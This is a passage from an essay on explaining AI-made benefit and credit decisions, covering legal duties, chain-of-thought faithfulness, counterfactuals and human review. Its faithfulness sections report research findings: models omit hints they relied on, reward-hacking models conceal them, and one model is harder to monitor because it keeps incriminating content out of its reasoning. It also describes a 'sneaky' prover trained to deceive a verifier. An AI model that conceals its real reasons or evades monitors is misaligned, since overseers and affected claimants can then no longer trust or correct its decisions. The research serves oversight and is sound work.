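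The commentary requires accurate reasons but not much detail. The reasons must relate to factors the lender actually considered, but the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. It must also name a factor even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with creditworthiness. An applicant can use such a notice to spot a wrong address or an old debt she has paid off, but it is much less useful for arguing that a factor should not count.

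The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, applied these rules to complex models in two circulars. In the first, from 2022, it said that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding their own method is no defence. In the second, from 2023, it warned lenders not to pick the nearest reason from the agency's sample form if it wasn't the real reason. The agency withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, but the act and Regulation B still require specific reasons.

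Colorado's legislature extended the idea beyond credit in 2024 with SB 24-205, which covered important decisions in areas such as employment, housing, health care and essential government services. Deployers would have had to state the principal reasons for an adverse decision, how far the AI system contributed to it, and what kinds of data the system processed. Lawmakers postponed the act before it took effect and have since passed SB 26-189, which is due to start on 1 January 2027.

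If the department had to give the benefit claimant its principal reasons, as American credit law requires of lenders, it might write "lung function" and "recent work history". That would be easier to read than an account of procedure and principles, and might be enough for her to notice that the lung readings belong to another patient. But the department would still have to know that those two factors, and not something else in the 600 pages, had led the model to refuse her.

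## What can truthfully be said about a frontier model's decision

The department could give the claimant four kinds of information about what led the model to refuse her: the explanation the model generates when asked, its chain of thought (the text it writes out as its reasoning before it answers), which documents in her file changed the result, and what researchers find when they examine the network's internal activity. She would need to be able to understand the information, and it would have to be faithful, meaning that it describes what actually produced the output. A clear letter attributing the refusal to her lung function would be unfaithful if the model would have refused her whatever her lung function was.

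### Testing faithfulness with planted hints

Nobody has a list of a model's real reasons to compare with its explanation, so researchers plant a reason themselves. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. Then they ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches from B to C, the hint presumably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. The faithfulness rate is the share of switches to the hinted answer in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

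Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hint, and *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their results. In cases where the hint had changed the answer, the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time, and that of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. Models trained to exploit hints for reward mentioned them in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

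Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that others can run them. The hints changed the answer 10,276 times, and the reasoning acknowledged them in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across the models, and a model's size explained little of the difference. The reasoning acknowledged 79.4% of hints that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of hints that the model had chosen that answer in an earlier conversation. This could be a problem for a benefits office, because a claimant's file may well contain earlier decisions about her.

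The rates also depend heavily on how researchers run the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's study, 74.8% in Young's, and 59% in Chua and Evans's *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025). Young thinks his figure is higher than Anthropic's because his hints were more explicit, his judge applied a broader standard, and the model may have changed in the meantime. Chua and Evans found a rate of only 7% for a DeepSeek model without the reasoning training, so this training may make models more faithful.

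*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning on standard questions, even without planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and argues for it differently each time. A good score on the hint test shows only that the reasoning mentioned the one factor the researchers planted. Nobody knows which of the 600 pages in the claimant's file to look for in the model's reasoning.

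### The reasons a model states

The claimant would probably get a finished letter, which may leave out even more than the chain of thought does. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared models' reasoning with their visible answers in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a hint. In 55.4% of them, words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the visible answer. In another 11.8%, they appeared in neither. One OpenAI model did not mention the hint in any of its 819 visible answers.

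These figures probably overstate how much a letter would leave out. Young's keywords included ordinary words such as "source" and "evaluation", which can appear in long reasoning by chance. The prompt also told the models only to select an answer, not to explain it. But the results show that the department can't assume a model's visible answer is a fair summary of its reasoning.

Asking a model directly for its reasons may not help much. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model's explanations are unlikely to come from genuine introspection, and that asking for one may change the decision. In *The Glass Box Paradox* (2025), the law professor Nita Farahany asks her students to choose among three explanations for a credit refusal. All of them prefer the one that says the applicant's debt-to-income ratio was 47% and the limit was 43%. She warns that somebody probably made up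 this explanation afterwards to approximate what a complex system had done.

Still, a model's stated reasons contain some information about how it behaves. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested how well other AI models could predict a model's behaviour with and without its explanations. The explanations improved the predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Explanations like these might help a claimant plan a new application, although the test did not involve human readers. They would be less useful for finding an error, because she could learn what the model usually does without learning whether it misjudged her.

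Explanations may also be better for some groups of people than for others. In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) gave five models 80 scenarios about hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgments. Each scenario came in two versions that differed only in the person's apparent gender, race, age or religion, or a combination of these. The prompt stated the decision, and the model only had to explain it. Veldanda reports significant differences on all eight measures, including length, tone and the number of distinct reasons.

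That result is weaker than it sounds, because the main test used the size of each difference and ignored its direction. Even random variation in wording would give an average above zero. When Veldanda took direction into account, only 4 of 25 comparisons were significant, and about one would be expected by chance. Women received explanations that were on average 17 words longer than men's. Muslims received about 1.5 fewer distinct reasons than Christians, but in only eight scenarios. The study used no human raters and does not establish that models consistently explain decisions worse to any one group. But one model sometimes wrote fewer than ten words about one person and several paragraphs about another in the same situation, so the department would be wise to compare its letters across groups.

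### Access to the chain of thought

The department may be unable to give the claimant the chain of thought. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) excludes models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet because outside users receive only summaries of their reasoning. Like the chain of thought, a summary could be unfaithful.

Even if the department had the full chain of reasoning, the claimant might not be able to follow it. Roytburg and her co-authors tested how much the reasoning of 12 open models helped weaker models by showing a weaker model longer and longer portions of it and checking when that model could reach the right answer. The reasoning of more accurate models tended to help less (correlation −0.39). The most accurate model ranked eleventh of the 12 for helpfulness, but one of the next most accurate ranked first. The readers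 were small AI models, which are at best a rough stand-in for a claimant or her lawyer.

A chain of thought may also be partly for show. Young cites work by Boppana and colleagues, who examined models' internal activity and found that models often settle on an answer early but keep writing out reasoning. An incomplete chain can still be useful for monitorability, which is how well a reader can use the chain to detect important facts about the model's behaviour. If the chain mentions that forty pages carry another patient's name, the claimant can use that fact even if the rest is unfaithful.

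The most capable models may be getting harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it can control its chain of thought better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI cautions that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often overall. The results therefore don't show that such a model would hide its reasons for refusing someone a benefit.

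Future designs might put less of the reasoning into words. OpenAI's Astra reportedly uses a looped transformer, a network that runs information through the same layers several times, so it can do more computation without writing anything. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra's reasoning than about other companies extending the technique until people can't read a model's reasoning at all.

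### Which inputs mattered

The department can learn something about a document's effect without relying on the model's own account by removing the document and running the case again. If the refusal consistently becomes an award without a particular lung test, the department can truthfully tell the claimant that the model would have awarded the benefit without that test. She can easily understand this, and if the test belongs to another patient, she has a strong ground for challenging the refusal. The counterfactual explanations that the Court of Justice suggested rely on similar comparisons.

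This method can miss important causes, however. Suppose two letters both report that the claimant can walk a mile. Removing both would reverse the refusal, but removing either one changes nothing because the other is still there, so each looks irrelevant. The department could test pairs of pages, but a 600-page file contains 179,700 pairs and about 35.8 million groups of three. Even when a test shows that a page mattered, it doesn't show whether the model read the page correctly or gave it sensible weight.

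Developers can also use such tests to train models to explain their decisions more faithfully. In the method from *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), researchers insert a factor into a question and check whether it changes the model's decision. The model earns a reward if its explanation mentions a factor that made a difference or omits one that didn't, so it can't do well by mentioning everything. But the training directly rewards honesty only about the factors that researchers insert, and the combined effect of three illnesses is much harder to insert than a single sentence.

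### Findings from inside the network

A model's internal activity consists of long lists of numbers, and interpretability researchers look for patterns in them that correspond to concepts. They can then strengthen or weaken a pattern and see whether the output changes. *NeuroFaith* (2025) uses this idea to check explanations, by identifying the main concepts in a model's stated reasons and testing whether they influence its predictions. If the department's letter cited lung function, a researcher could alter the internal pattern for lung function and see whether the refusal changed.

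Such a test would be better evidence of faithfulness than anything the model writes about itself. But the method starts from the stated reasons, so it is better suited to confirming a reason in the letter than to finding one the letter left out. It also requires access to the model's internal numbers, which a department that rents a closed model usually lacks. The claimant would need an expert to interpret the results, and some of the patterns may not match any concept people already have.

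### Teaching people what a system has learned

People can sometimes learn concepts that a machine discovered first. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns associated with its plans. They kept patterns that contained information missing from human games and that another AI system could learn. They then turned positions that illustrated each pattern into puzzles for four grandmasters.

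The grandmasters first solved puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. All four improved:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles in each test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
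| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop forward to provoke a pawn advance, then retreated the bishop to another square. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to that square, but after seeing the calculations could explain how the pawn advance weakened the opponent's position. In another case, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed the move in a related puzzle afterwards.

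The evidence is encouraging but thin. The fourth grandmaster's improvement was one extra puzzle, and the new puzzles may have been easier. The participants were also among the best players in the world, in a game where people can test a plan by playing it out. The department's specialists might learn from its model similarly, for example by studying cases where the model was right and they were wrong. But this would teach them general lessons about combinations of illnesses, and they would still have to work out whether one of those lessons explained the claimant's refusal.

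### Solutions that weaker checkers can follow

Developers can also train a model to write solutions that people find easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with grade-school mathematics. When they first trained a model only to get the right answer, it became more accurate, but its solutions became harder to follow, and people given 45 seconds to check each one made more mistakes.

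The researchers then trained a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier, over several rounds. The prover earned a reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and wrong ones in its sneaky role. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. Ideally, it would accept every correct solution from the helpful prover and reject every wrong solution, including those written to deceive it. As training progressed, people became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, even though the researchers had trained it to convince a small model rather than a person.

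Kirchner's easier-to-check model solved about 60% of the problems, while the model trained only for correctness solved about 80%, according to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026). Researchers call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. Kim and Lee avoided it by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution in a form that was easier to check. The first model's accuracy was 57.0%, and the rewritten solutions scored 56.9%. However, their models were small, and they did not test whether people could check the solutions more easily.

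Kim and Lee call a rewritten solution faithful if it reaches the same final answer as the original, and the rewritten solutions did so 99.8% of the time. The rewrite doesn't have to describe how the first model reached that answer. This is fine for arithmetic, where a correct derivation proves the answer however somebody found it. But a benefits letter written this way could satisfy this definition and still contain nothing about why the model refused the claimant.

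In mathematics, people can be sure that a result is valid even if nobody understands why it is true. If someone writes a proof in a formal language, a fairly simple program can check every step against fixed rules. If every step passes, the theorem follows from its assumptions. People still need to check that the formal statement means what they intended.

Benefit decisions have no comparable checker. A program could confirm that the claimant had paid enough contributions or that the department used this year's income limit. But no accepted set of axioms determines whether fatigue, lung disease and arthritis together make someone unable to work. Medical reports can be mistaken or contradict one another, and applying legal terms such as "reasonable" requires judgment. If the department entered "she is fit for work" as an assumption, a program could prove that the claimant does not qualify,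 but her fitness for work is the point in dispute.

Legibility training has a related limitation, because both experiments used problems with known answers. The department could use its specialist panels' judgments in a similar way, but only for the sample of claimants they examine. If the panels shared a mistaken belief about an illness, the training could reward convincing explanations based on that belief.

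### Justifications and causal accounts

A justification gives reasons that would support a decision, while a causal account describes what produced it. A doctor might refuse a claimant because she dislikes him, then cite a medical report that shows he can work. The report would justify the refusal, but her dislike would have caused it. Kirchner and colleagues similarly distinguish explaining how a model reasoned from helping others check whether its answer is correct.

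Frontier models can easily produce justifications. In Veldanda's experiment, the models explained decisions they hadn't made, and explained the opposite decisions when asked. A plausible letter is therefore weak evidence that the refusal was right. It can still help because the claimant or her lawyer can check whether the reports it cites exist and support the conclusion. But if she shows that they don't, the department could ask the model for a new justification and keep the refusal. A justification also can't prove that the model didn't rely on a forbidden ground, such as her ethnicity.

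The law's wording seems to require mainly an account of what caused the decision. The Court of Justice requires an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied", and American credit rules require lenders to give reasons related to factors they actually considered. Both are also meant to give people reasons they can use. With a points-based credit score, the cause and the reason usually coincide, because a low score for existing debt both causes the refusal and is the lender's reason for it. They separate with a frontier model, which can give a complete and readable justification, while its deployer can give only parts of a causal account, such as how the decision changes when certain documents are removed.

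Buijsman's proposal that an official should explain the final decision herself could partly close this gap. The official would check the model's stated reasons against the file and refuse the claim only if the file supported them, so the letter could truthfully describe why the department refused it. If the claimant proved the reasons wrong, the department would have to withdraw the refusal and reconsider the claim, and could not simply ask the model for better reasons.

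## Counterfactual explanations, recourse and evidence of error

In CK's case, the Court of Justice suggested counterfactual explanations, which usually describe the smallest change in the inputs that would have led to a different decision. A deployer can find them without understanding how a complex model works internally. They can help people plan what to do next, but it is much less clear that they help anyone show that a decision was wrong.

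### The nearest input with a different result

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) developed this method in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, a refused borrower who earns £30,000 learns that she would have got the loan if she had earned £45,000. Wachter and Mittelstadt argued the same year that the GDPR contains no right to explanation, but all three thought deployers should offer counterfactuals anyway, for both favourable and unfavourable decisions.

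To find such a statement, a computer searches for the altered input x′ that solves

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

Here x is the person's actual data, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered data, y′ is the output she wants, and d is the distance between the altered and actual data. The first term penalizes missing the desired output, and the second keeps the changes small. The computer raises the weight λ until the search gets close enough to the desired output.

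Suppose a bank's score is twice the applicant's income (in tens of thousands of euros) minus three times her number of debts, and the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 3. An applicant who earns €30,000 and has two debts scores 2 × 3 − 3 × 2 = 0, so the bank refuses her. She would have scored 3 with one debt (6 − 3) or with an income of €45,000 (9 − 6). The bank can therefore truthfully tell her that it would have approved her with one debt fewer or with €15,000 more income.

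The bank's measure of distance determines which of these changes is smaller. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the amount that feature typically varies among applicants (its median absolute deviation) and adding up the results. If incomes typically differ from the median by €10,000 and the number of debts by one, the extra income is 1.5 units away and closing a debt is 1 unit away. If incomes typically differ by €20,000, the extra income is only 0.75 units away and becomes the smaller change, even though the applicant and the bank's formula are the same.

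Both answers are true, but they describe only the bank's formula, so neither implies that the refusal was right. One of the two debts might belong to a stranger with the same name, in which case the applicant's real score is 3 and the bank should have approved her. Or three points per debt might be too harsh for someone whose debts are small, and she would have repaid the loan. The bank would send her the same two sentences whether or not it had made one of these mistakes.

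### Changes a person can make

The nearest counterfactual may be useless for planning, for instance if the applicant would have had to be ten years younger. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, therefore search for the cheapest change that the person could actually make:

$$\min_{a \in A(x)} \text{cost}(a; x) \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x + a) = +1$$

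In this formula, a is a set of changes to her data, A(x) is the set of changes open to her, and +1 means approval. A(x) excludes changes to fixed features such as age and allows some changes in one direction only, since people can gain a doctorate but not lose one. The method works for models that add up weighted features, like the bank's formula. It can also list several options. In one hypothetical example, a refused applicant could cut her credit cards from five to three, reduce her debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or open a savings account and a retirement account.

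The search can also prove that no feasible change would work. If the applicant lives on a fixed pension and can't pay off either debt, the bank will refuse her for as long as it uses this formula. The bank or a regulator could run the search on a sample of applicants and count how many are in this position. Ustun and colleagues show that even a perfectly accurate model can leave some people with no way to qualify if it uses just one feature that they can't change.

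In real life, changing one feature often changes others. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of a man who earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank. The lender approves people whose salary plus five times their bank balance comes to $225,000. Under the ordinary method, he would have to raise his salary to $100,000 or his balance to $30,000. But if people save 30% of what they earn, a $10,000 raise would be enough, because it would also add $3,000 to his balance (85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000).

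The advice can also fail because of side effects. If the refused applicant finds a job that pays €45,000 but has to buy a car on credit to commute, she has three debts and her score is 9 − 9 = 0 again. Karimi and colleagues would avoid this by searching for the action that takes the least effort and working out its effects on all the other features before checking the result. To do that, the bank needs to know how the features affect one another. Wachter and colleagues left out such causal models partly because accurate ones are difficult to build.

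### Where the advice fails

The bank's formula has two features, so the applicant has few ways to qualify. With more features, a great many answers can be almost equally close, and arbitrary technical choices determine which one comes first. Wachter and colleagues show this with a small neural network that predicts law students' grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. They asked what would have given one black student an average prediction. With a simple measure of distance, the answer was a grade average of 5.3 instead of 3.3, slightly better exam results and being white. When they adjusted the measure for how much each feature varies, the grade average stayed at 3.3, but the student still had to be white and needed an exam score of 33.5 instead of 28.

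They recommend giving people several different counterfactuals. But a deployer that chooses the counterfactuals can choose harmless ones. A law school using this network could tell the student about exam scores and never mention race. Huang and Grote (2026) discuss this danger in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* as "explanation hacking", a term they take from Sullivan and Kasirzadeh.

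Advice can also become outdated when the deployer retrains the model. Ustun and colleagues guarantee recourse only for a fixed model. Suppose the applicant spends a year paying off one debt, during which the bank retrains its model on new data and begins to deduct four points per debt instead of three. She now scores 6 − 4 = 2, and the bank refuses her again although she followed its advice. The bank could promise to honour its advice for a certain time, but it would then be lending to people whom its newer model rates as too risky.

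Some changes alter the model's output without making the person a better candidate. An applicant could follow the advice to open a savings account and a retirement account, leave both empty, and be no more likely to repay. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, report that their model for a German credit data set refused someone who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved the same person for a larger loan of 1,382. The model was poor, with 68% of its test cases right. Approving everyone would have done slightly better, since 70% of the borrowers in the data were good risks. But accurate models can also behave this way. The mathematics used to find counterfactuals can also be used to find almost invisible changes to a photograph that cause an image classifier to mislabel it.

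In the benefit claimant's case, "nearest" is hard to define. The department can measure the gap between two incomes, but there is no natural distance between two versions of a 600-page file. If it counts altered words, deleting "not" from a consultant's letter is a much smaller change than adding a four-page report from a specialist. The deletion might reverse the decision, but only the report is something she could honestly obtain. Comparing the overall meaning of the files would not help much either, because two files can be nearly identical apart from the one fact on which her claim depends. The department would probably do better to stop looking for the nearest file and test a list of realistic changes, such as removing a document, correcting a date or adding a report.

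### Asking a language model for its own counterfactual

Asking the model what would have changed its decision would be easier. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can answer that question. They used three simple tasks, such as predicting from a person's age and education whether they earn more than $50,000. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so the researchers could run a model on all of them and find the nearest counterfactual. They then asked the model for a change that would reverse its prediction, and checked in a fresh conversation whether it did.

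When the researchers simply asked for a counterfactual, the models usually gave one that worked but changed far too much. Every change that OpenAI's o3 suggested reversed its prediction. But when asked what would make it value a house at over $1.5 million, in 46% of cases it described the largest house possible, with 10,000 square feet and four floors. An owner would learn almost nothing from this answer, although it is correct.

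When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models mostly suggested changes that were too small to change the outcome. On the income task, the average share of suggestions that worked fell from 97% to 36%. No model found the true nearest counterfactual more than 32% of the time on any task.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better, although the more capable models in the study had no clear advantage. The tasks were also much simpler than assessing a medical file. If the department sent the claimant its model's unchecked explanation that a shorter walking distance would have changed the result, she might spend months gathering evidence of that distance for nothing. The department can avoid this by changing the distance in her file and running the model again before it sends the letter.

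### Levels of contestability

Even a counterfactual that the deployer has tested may not help the affected person contest the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues try to specify what she would have to show, starting from the deployer's aims. A bank, for example, wants to lend to people who will repay, so it estimates each applicant's probability of repaying and lends if the estimate is above a threshold it has chosen. The decision can be wrong in two ways. It may not follow from the applicant's true data and the bank's threshold, because the bank has wrong data or a wrong estimate. Or it may follow from both and still be wrong, because the bank rejected an applicant who would have repaid.

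They use this distinction to define four levels, from the strongest grounds for reversing a decision to the weakest:

| Level | What the affected person can show | Evidence that reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision was wrong about her, since she would have repaid | Overruling evidence |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision does not follow from her true data and the bank's own threshold | Wrong input data, predictive multiplicity |
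| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly about someone with similar data | Counterfactuals, Anchors |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is wrong for someone with similar data | LIME |

LIME and Anchors are two popular explanation tools. LIME fits a simple formula to the model's outputs for cases similar to the person's, which shows whether each feature raises or lowers the estimate in those cases. Anchors searches for a few conditions, such as a loan period of more than 31 months, that are enough to keep the decision the same in similar cases.

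People can use any of these tools to notice that a model behaves oddly. In the German case, it makes no sense to refuse 1,344 and approve 1,382. Applications this similar should get the same answer, so the model is wrong about at least one of them. But the mistake may be the approval, in which case the refusal was correct.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove this limit with counterexamples. In a simplified version, each applicant has one feature, x, between 0 and 1, which equals her true probability of repaying. The bank wants to lend when this probability is above 0.5, but its faulty model estimates it as 2x when x is below 0.5 and 2 − 2x otherwise, so the bank approves applicants with x between 0.25 and 0.75.

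An applicant at 0.2 is refused and learns that she would have been approved at 0.26. Such different results for such close values suggest a mistake, and the mistake is that the bank approves people at 0.26. Her refusal is correct. LIME would show that the model's estimate for someone at 0.6 falls as x rises, which is clearly wrong, but the bank is right to approve that person. Anchors would show that the model approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75. Those approvals are wrong for people below 0.5, but right for an applicant at 0.55. Each tool exposes a real fault in the model, but the decisions about these three applicants should stand.

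### Evidence that can reverse a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that go further. The simplest is evidence that the input data were wrong. If the refused applicant proves that one of the two debts isn't hers, the bank can run its formula again and get a score of 3. It could then defend the refusal only by arguing that its own model is unreliable. To make such challenges possible, Freiesleben and colleagues want deployers to show people the data used and give them what-if access, which lets them run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs. With this access, the benefit claimant could test her file without the other patient's scan, instead of relying on the department to do it.

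Overruling evidence is information that the model never considered. A student accused of cheating might produce her handwritten notes and earlier drafts. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that taking more evidence into account never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, provided the model makes the best possible use of it. A credit model with twenty fixed features has no input for a handwritten note, so the applicant must persuade an official that it matters. A frontier model can read almost any new document, but it does not always make the best use of what it reads, and a letter that changes its output may be persuasive without being informative.

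Predictive multiplicity occurs when models that are equally well supported by the data disagree about the same person. Developers make many arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as the random numbers they start from. Other choices would have produced a model of about the same quality that treats some people differently. For example, the bank might train 100 equally good models by the same process and find that 30 approve the applicant and 70 refuse her.

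If her data justify a refusal, the 30 models that approve her are wrong. If her data justify an approval, the 70 that refuse her are wrong. Either way, at least 30 of the 100 are wrong about her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove the general rule:

$$P(\text{error}) \geq \min\{P(\text{approve}),\, P(\text{refuse})\}$$

The smaller share among the 100 models, here 30%, is an estimate of this lower bound. The rule assumes that the bank's data about her is correct.

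This number estimates a lower bound on the chance that a model picked at random from this process would be wrong about her, not the chance that her refusal was wrong. The bank has already picked a model, which refused her, and whether that refusal was right depends on which group of models is right. The bound can never exceed 50%. It falls to zero if all 100 models agree, even though they may all have learned the same mistake from the same data.

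These grounds alone would hardly justify reversing a decision, since the bank could reply that most of its models still reject her. The number is better evidence that her case is close and that someone should look at it again. Freiesleben and colleagues want deployers to report it to everyone they make decisions about. They say the GDPR arguably already gives people a right to it, along with what-if access and the chance to submit new evidence, though the Court of Justice seemed to require less.

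### When only one model exists

A bank can train 100 small models cheaply, but the benefits department uses a single frontier model. Nobody will train 99 more of those to check one claim, so the department would need a substitute for the set of models.

It could run the same model on her file many times, perhaps with slightly different instructions. Mayne and colleagues gave one model 50 rewordings of the income task, and its predictions were stable except in a narrow band of borderline cases. The reasoning behind the bound also applies to repeated runs, because there is still only one right answer. If 30 of 100 runs award the benefit, at least 30 of the runs are wrong, and a claimant whose refusal came from a single run can fairly complain that she may have been unlucky. But 100 refusals out of 100 would prove very little, because every run uses the same network, which could misjudge the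 combined effect of her three illnesses every time.

Models from rival companies differ more from each other, but there are only a few of them, and the department would have to check against its specialist panels that they are equally accurate on benefit claims. They may also share mistakes because they learned from similar text. If two of five such models would award the benefit and three would not, at least two are wrong about her. This doesn't mean that the department's own process would get her case wrong at least 40% of the time, because the five models are not a random sample from that process.

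The department might get closer by training one general model further many times, each time on a different random sample of past claims. It could keep the versions that match the specialists equally well and compare their results on her file. This would show how much her result depends on the last stage of training, but it would not reveal mistakes the general model had already learned, because every version would inherit them.

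### Counterfactuals as grounds for a review

Huang and Grote are less dismissive of counterfactuals, mainly because they set a lower standard. They distinguish information sufficient to trigger a review from information sufficient to overturn a decision, and they count a decision as contestable if the person can meet the first standard. On that view, the odd result in the German credit data could be useful even though it doesn't prove the refusal was wrong. But Freiesleben and colleagues point out that most models make errors somewhere. If any nearby error were enough for a review, almost everyone could demand one.

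Counterfactuals are more powerful as evidence of discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside. A job applicant who learns that she would have got an interview if she had been white does not need to prove that the model misjudged her ability, because the employer relied on something it was not allowed to consider. Some applicants need further evidence. Kyle Behm, for example, would also have had to show that he scored badly on the personality test because of his bipolar disorder, and that the disorder had little to do with the job.

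This creates a conflict with recourse. A method that considers only changes people can make will leave out race, sex and age, so a deployer who follows the best recourse research may never produce the counterfactuals that could expose discrimination. Testing each characteristic separately can also miss discrimination. Huang and Grote describe a model that rejects a woman who isn't white. It would still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but would accept her if she were a white man. With ten yes-or-no characteristics, a tester would have 1,023 combinations to check. Checking even one would be difficult in the claimant's file, because her ethnicity might show in her name, her birthplace, an interpreter's notes and the illnesses her doctors tested for.

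Huang and Grote also find counterfactuals inefficient for other errors. If a bank has recorded the wrong debts for a mortgage applicant, she might discover this from a counterfactual that happens to include her debt-to-income ratio, but showing her the record would be simpler. They also imagine a vegan whom a hospital's model rates as being at high risk of chronic fatigue, presumably because vegans often lack iron. But he has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause excess iron. Learning that his diet made the difference would help him only if he knew enough medicine to see why the usual pattern doesn't apply to him.

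They therefore propose letting people choose their own counterfactuals and test a limited number of them, with help from a case worker who knows the law, the subject and the model. This is close to the what-if access that Freiesleben and colleagues want, and it makes it harder for a deployer to give only convenient answers. The number is limited because someone with unlimited queries could reconstruct the model or learn private information about other people. But the limit also makes it easy to waste the queries. With ten queries and a 600-page file, the claimant would have to know roughly where the mistake was before she started, and a case worker would need time to read the file to tell her.

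## Human review when the reviewer is less accurate than the system

Even a case worker with time to read the whole file may judge it less accurately than the model. In the invented case, the department's doctors misjudge 12 claims in 100 and the model misjudges 5. Yet data protection law relies on people like these doctors to correct the model's mistakes.

### What counts as a real review

*Humans in the Lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London Councils, describes two legal roles for human review. An official's involvement before a decision is final can keep the decision from being "solely automated". Review afterwards is one of the safeguards for people affected by solely automated decisions.

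A reviewer in either role must do more than sign. In 2017 the EU's data protection authorities wrote that human involvement must be meaningful and "not a token review" (reported in Rijo 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). An older post by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, quotes European guidance that the reviewer must have "appropriate authority and capability to change the decision".

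On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal dealt with this issue in three judgments on the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In one, Uber had deactivated four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. It argued that its software took only the first step, and that two members of its risk team then examined each case. But according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber did not explain how these employees had influenced the decisions about three drivers, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted them. Uber had not shown that the team's work was much more than "a purely symbolic act", in the words of WageIndicator's *April 2023* case summary. Its argument was stronger for the fourth driver, because someone had interviewed that driver in person before the deactivation.

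In the Ola case, drivers wanted information about their fraud probability scores, their earning profiles and how the company allocated rides. The court granted most of the requests in the three cases, but held that the right to information about a system's logic covers only decisions made solely by automated means. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, criticises this limit because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a person's decision. On the court's reading, the benefit claimant could lose her right to an explanation of the model if a department doctor had properly considered her case before the refusal.

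Regulators have an easier task when no human was involved. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts. In *Automated decisions* (2026), the French authority, CNIL, cites the "complete absence of human intervention". Uber has appealed and, according to a report carried by Euronext, says it never automated permanent deactivations.

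In Britain, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* calls a decision solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision results from profiling, and ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that these rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions.

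In the regulator's draft guidance from March 2026, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) says that the person involved should have authority to change the decision, understand the system's logic and limitations, and consider the relevant data. She must do this for every decision before the deployer applies it, so occasional spot checks are not enough. For reviews after a decision, ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) adds that the reviewer should see all the data the system used and consider any new evidence from the affected person. In November 2026 a statutory code of practice was still forthcoming, according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026).

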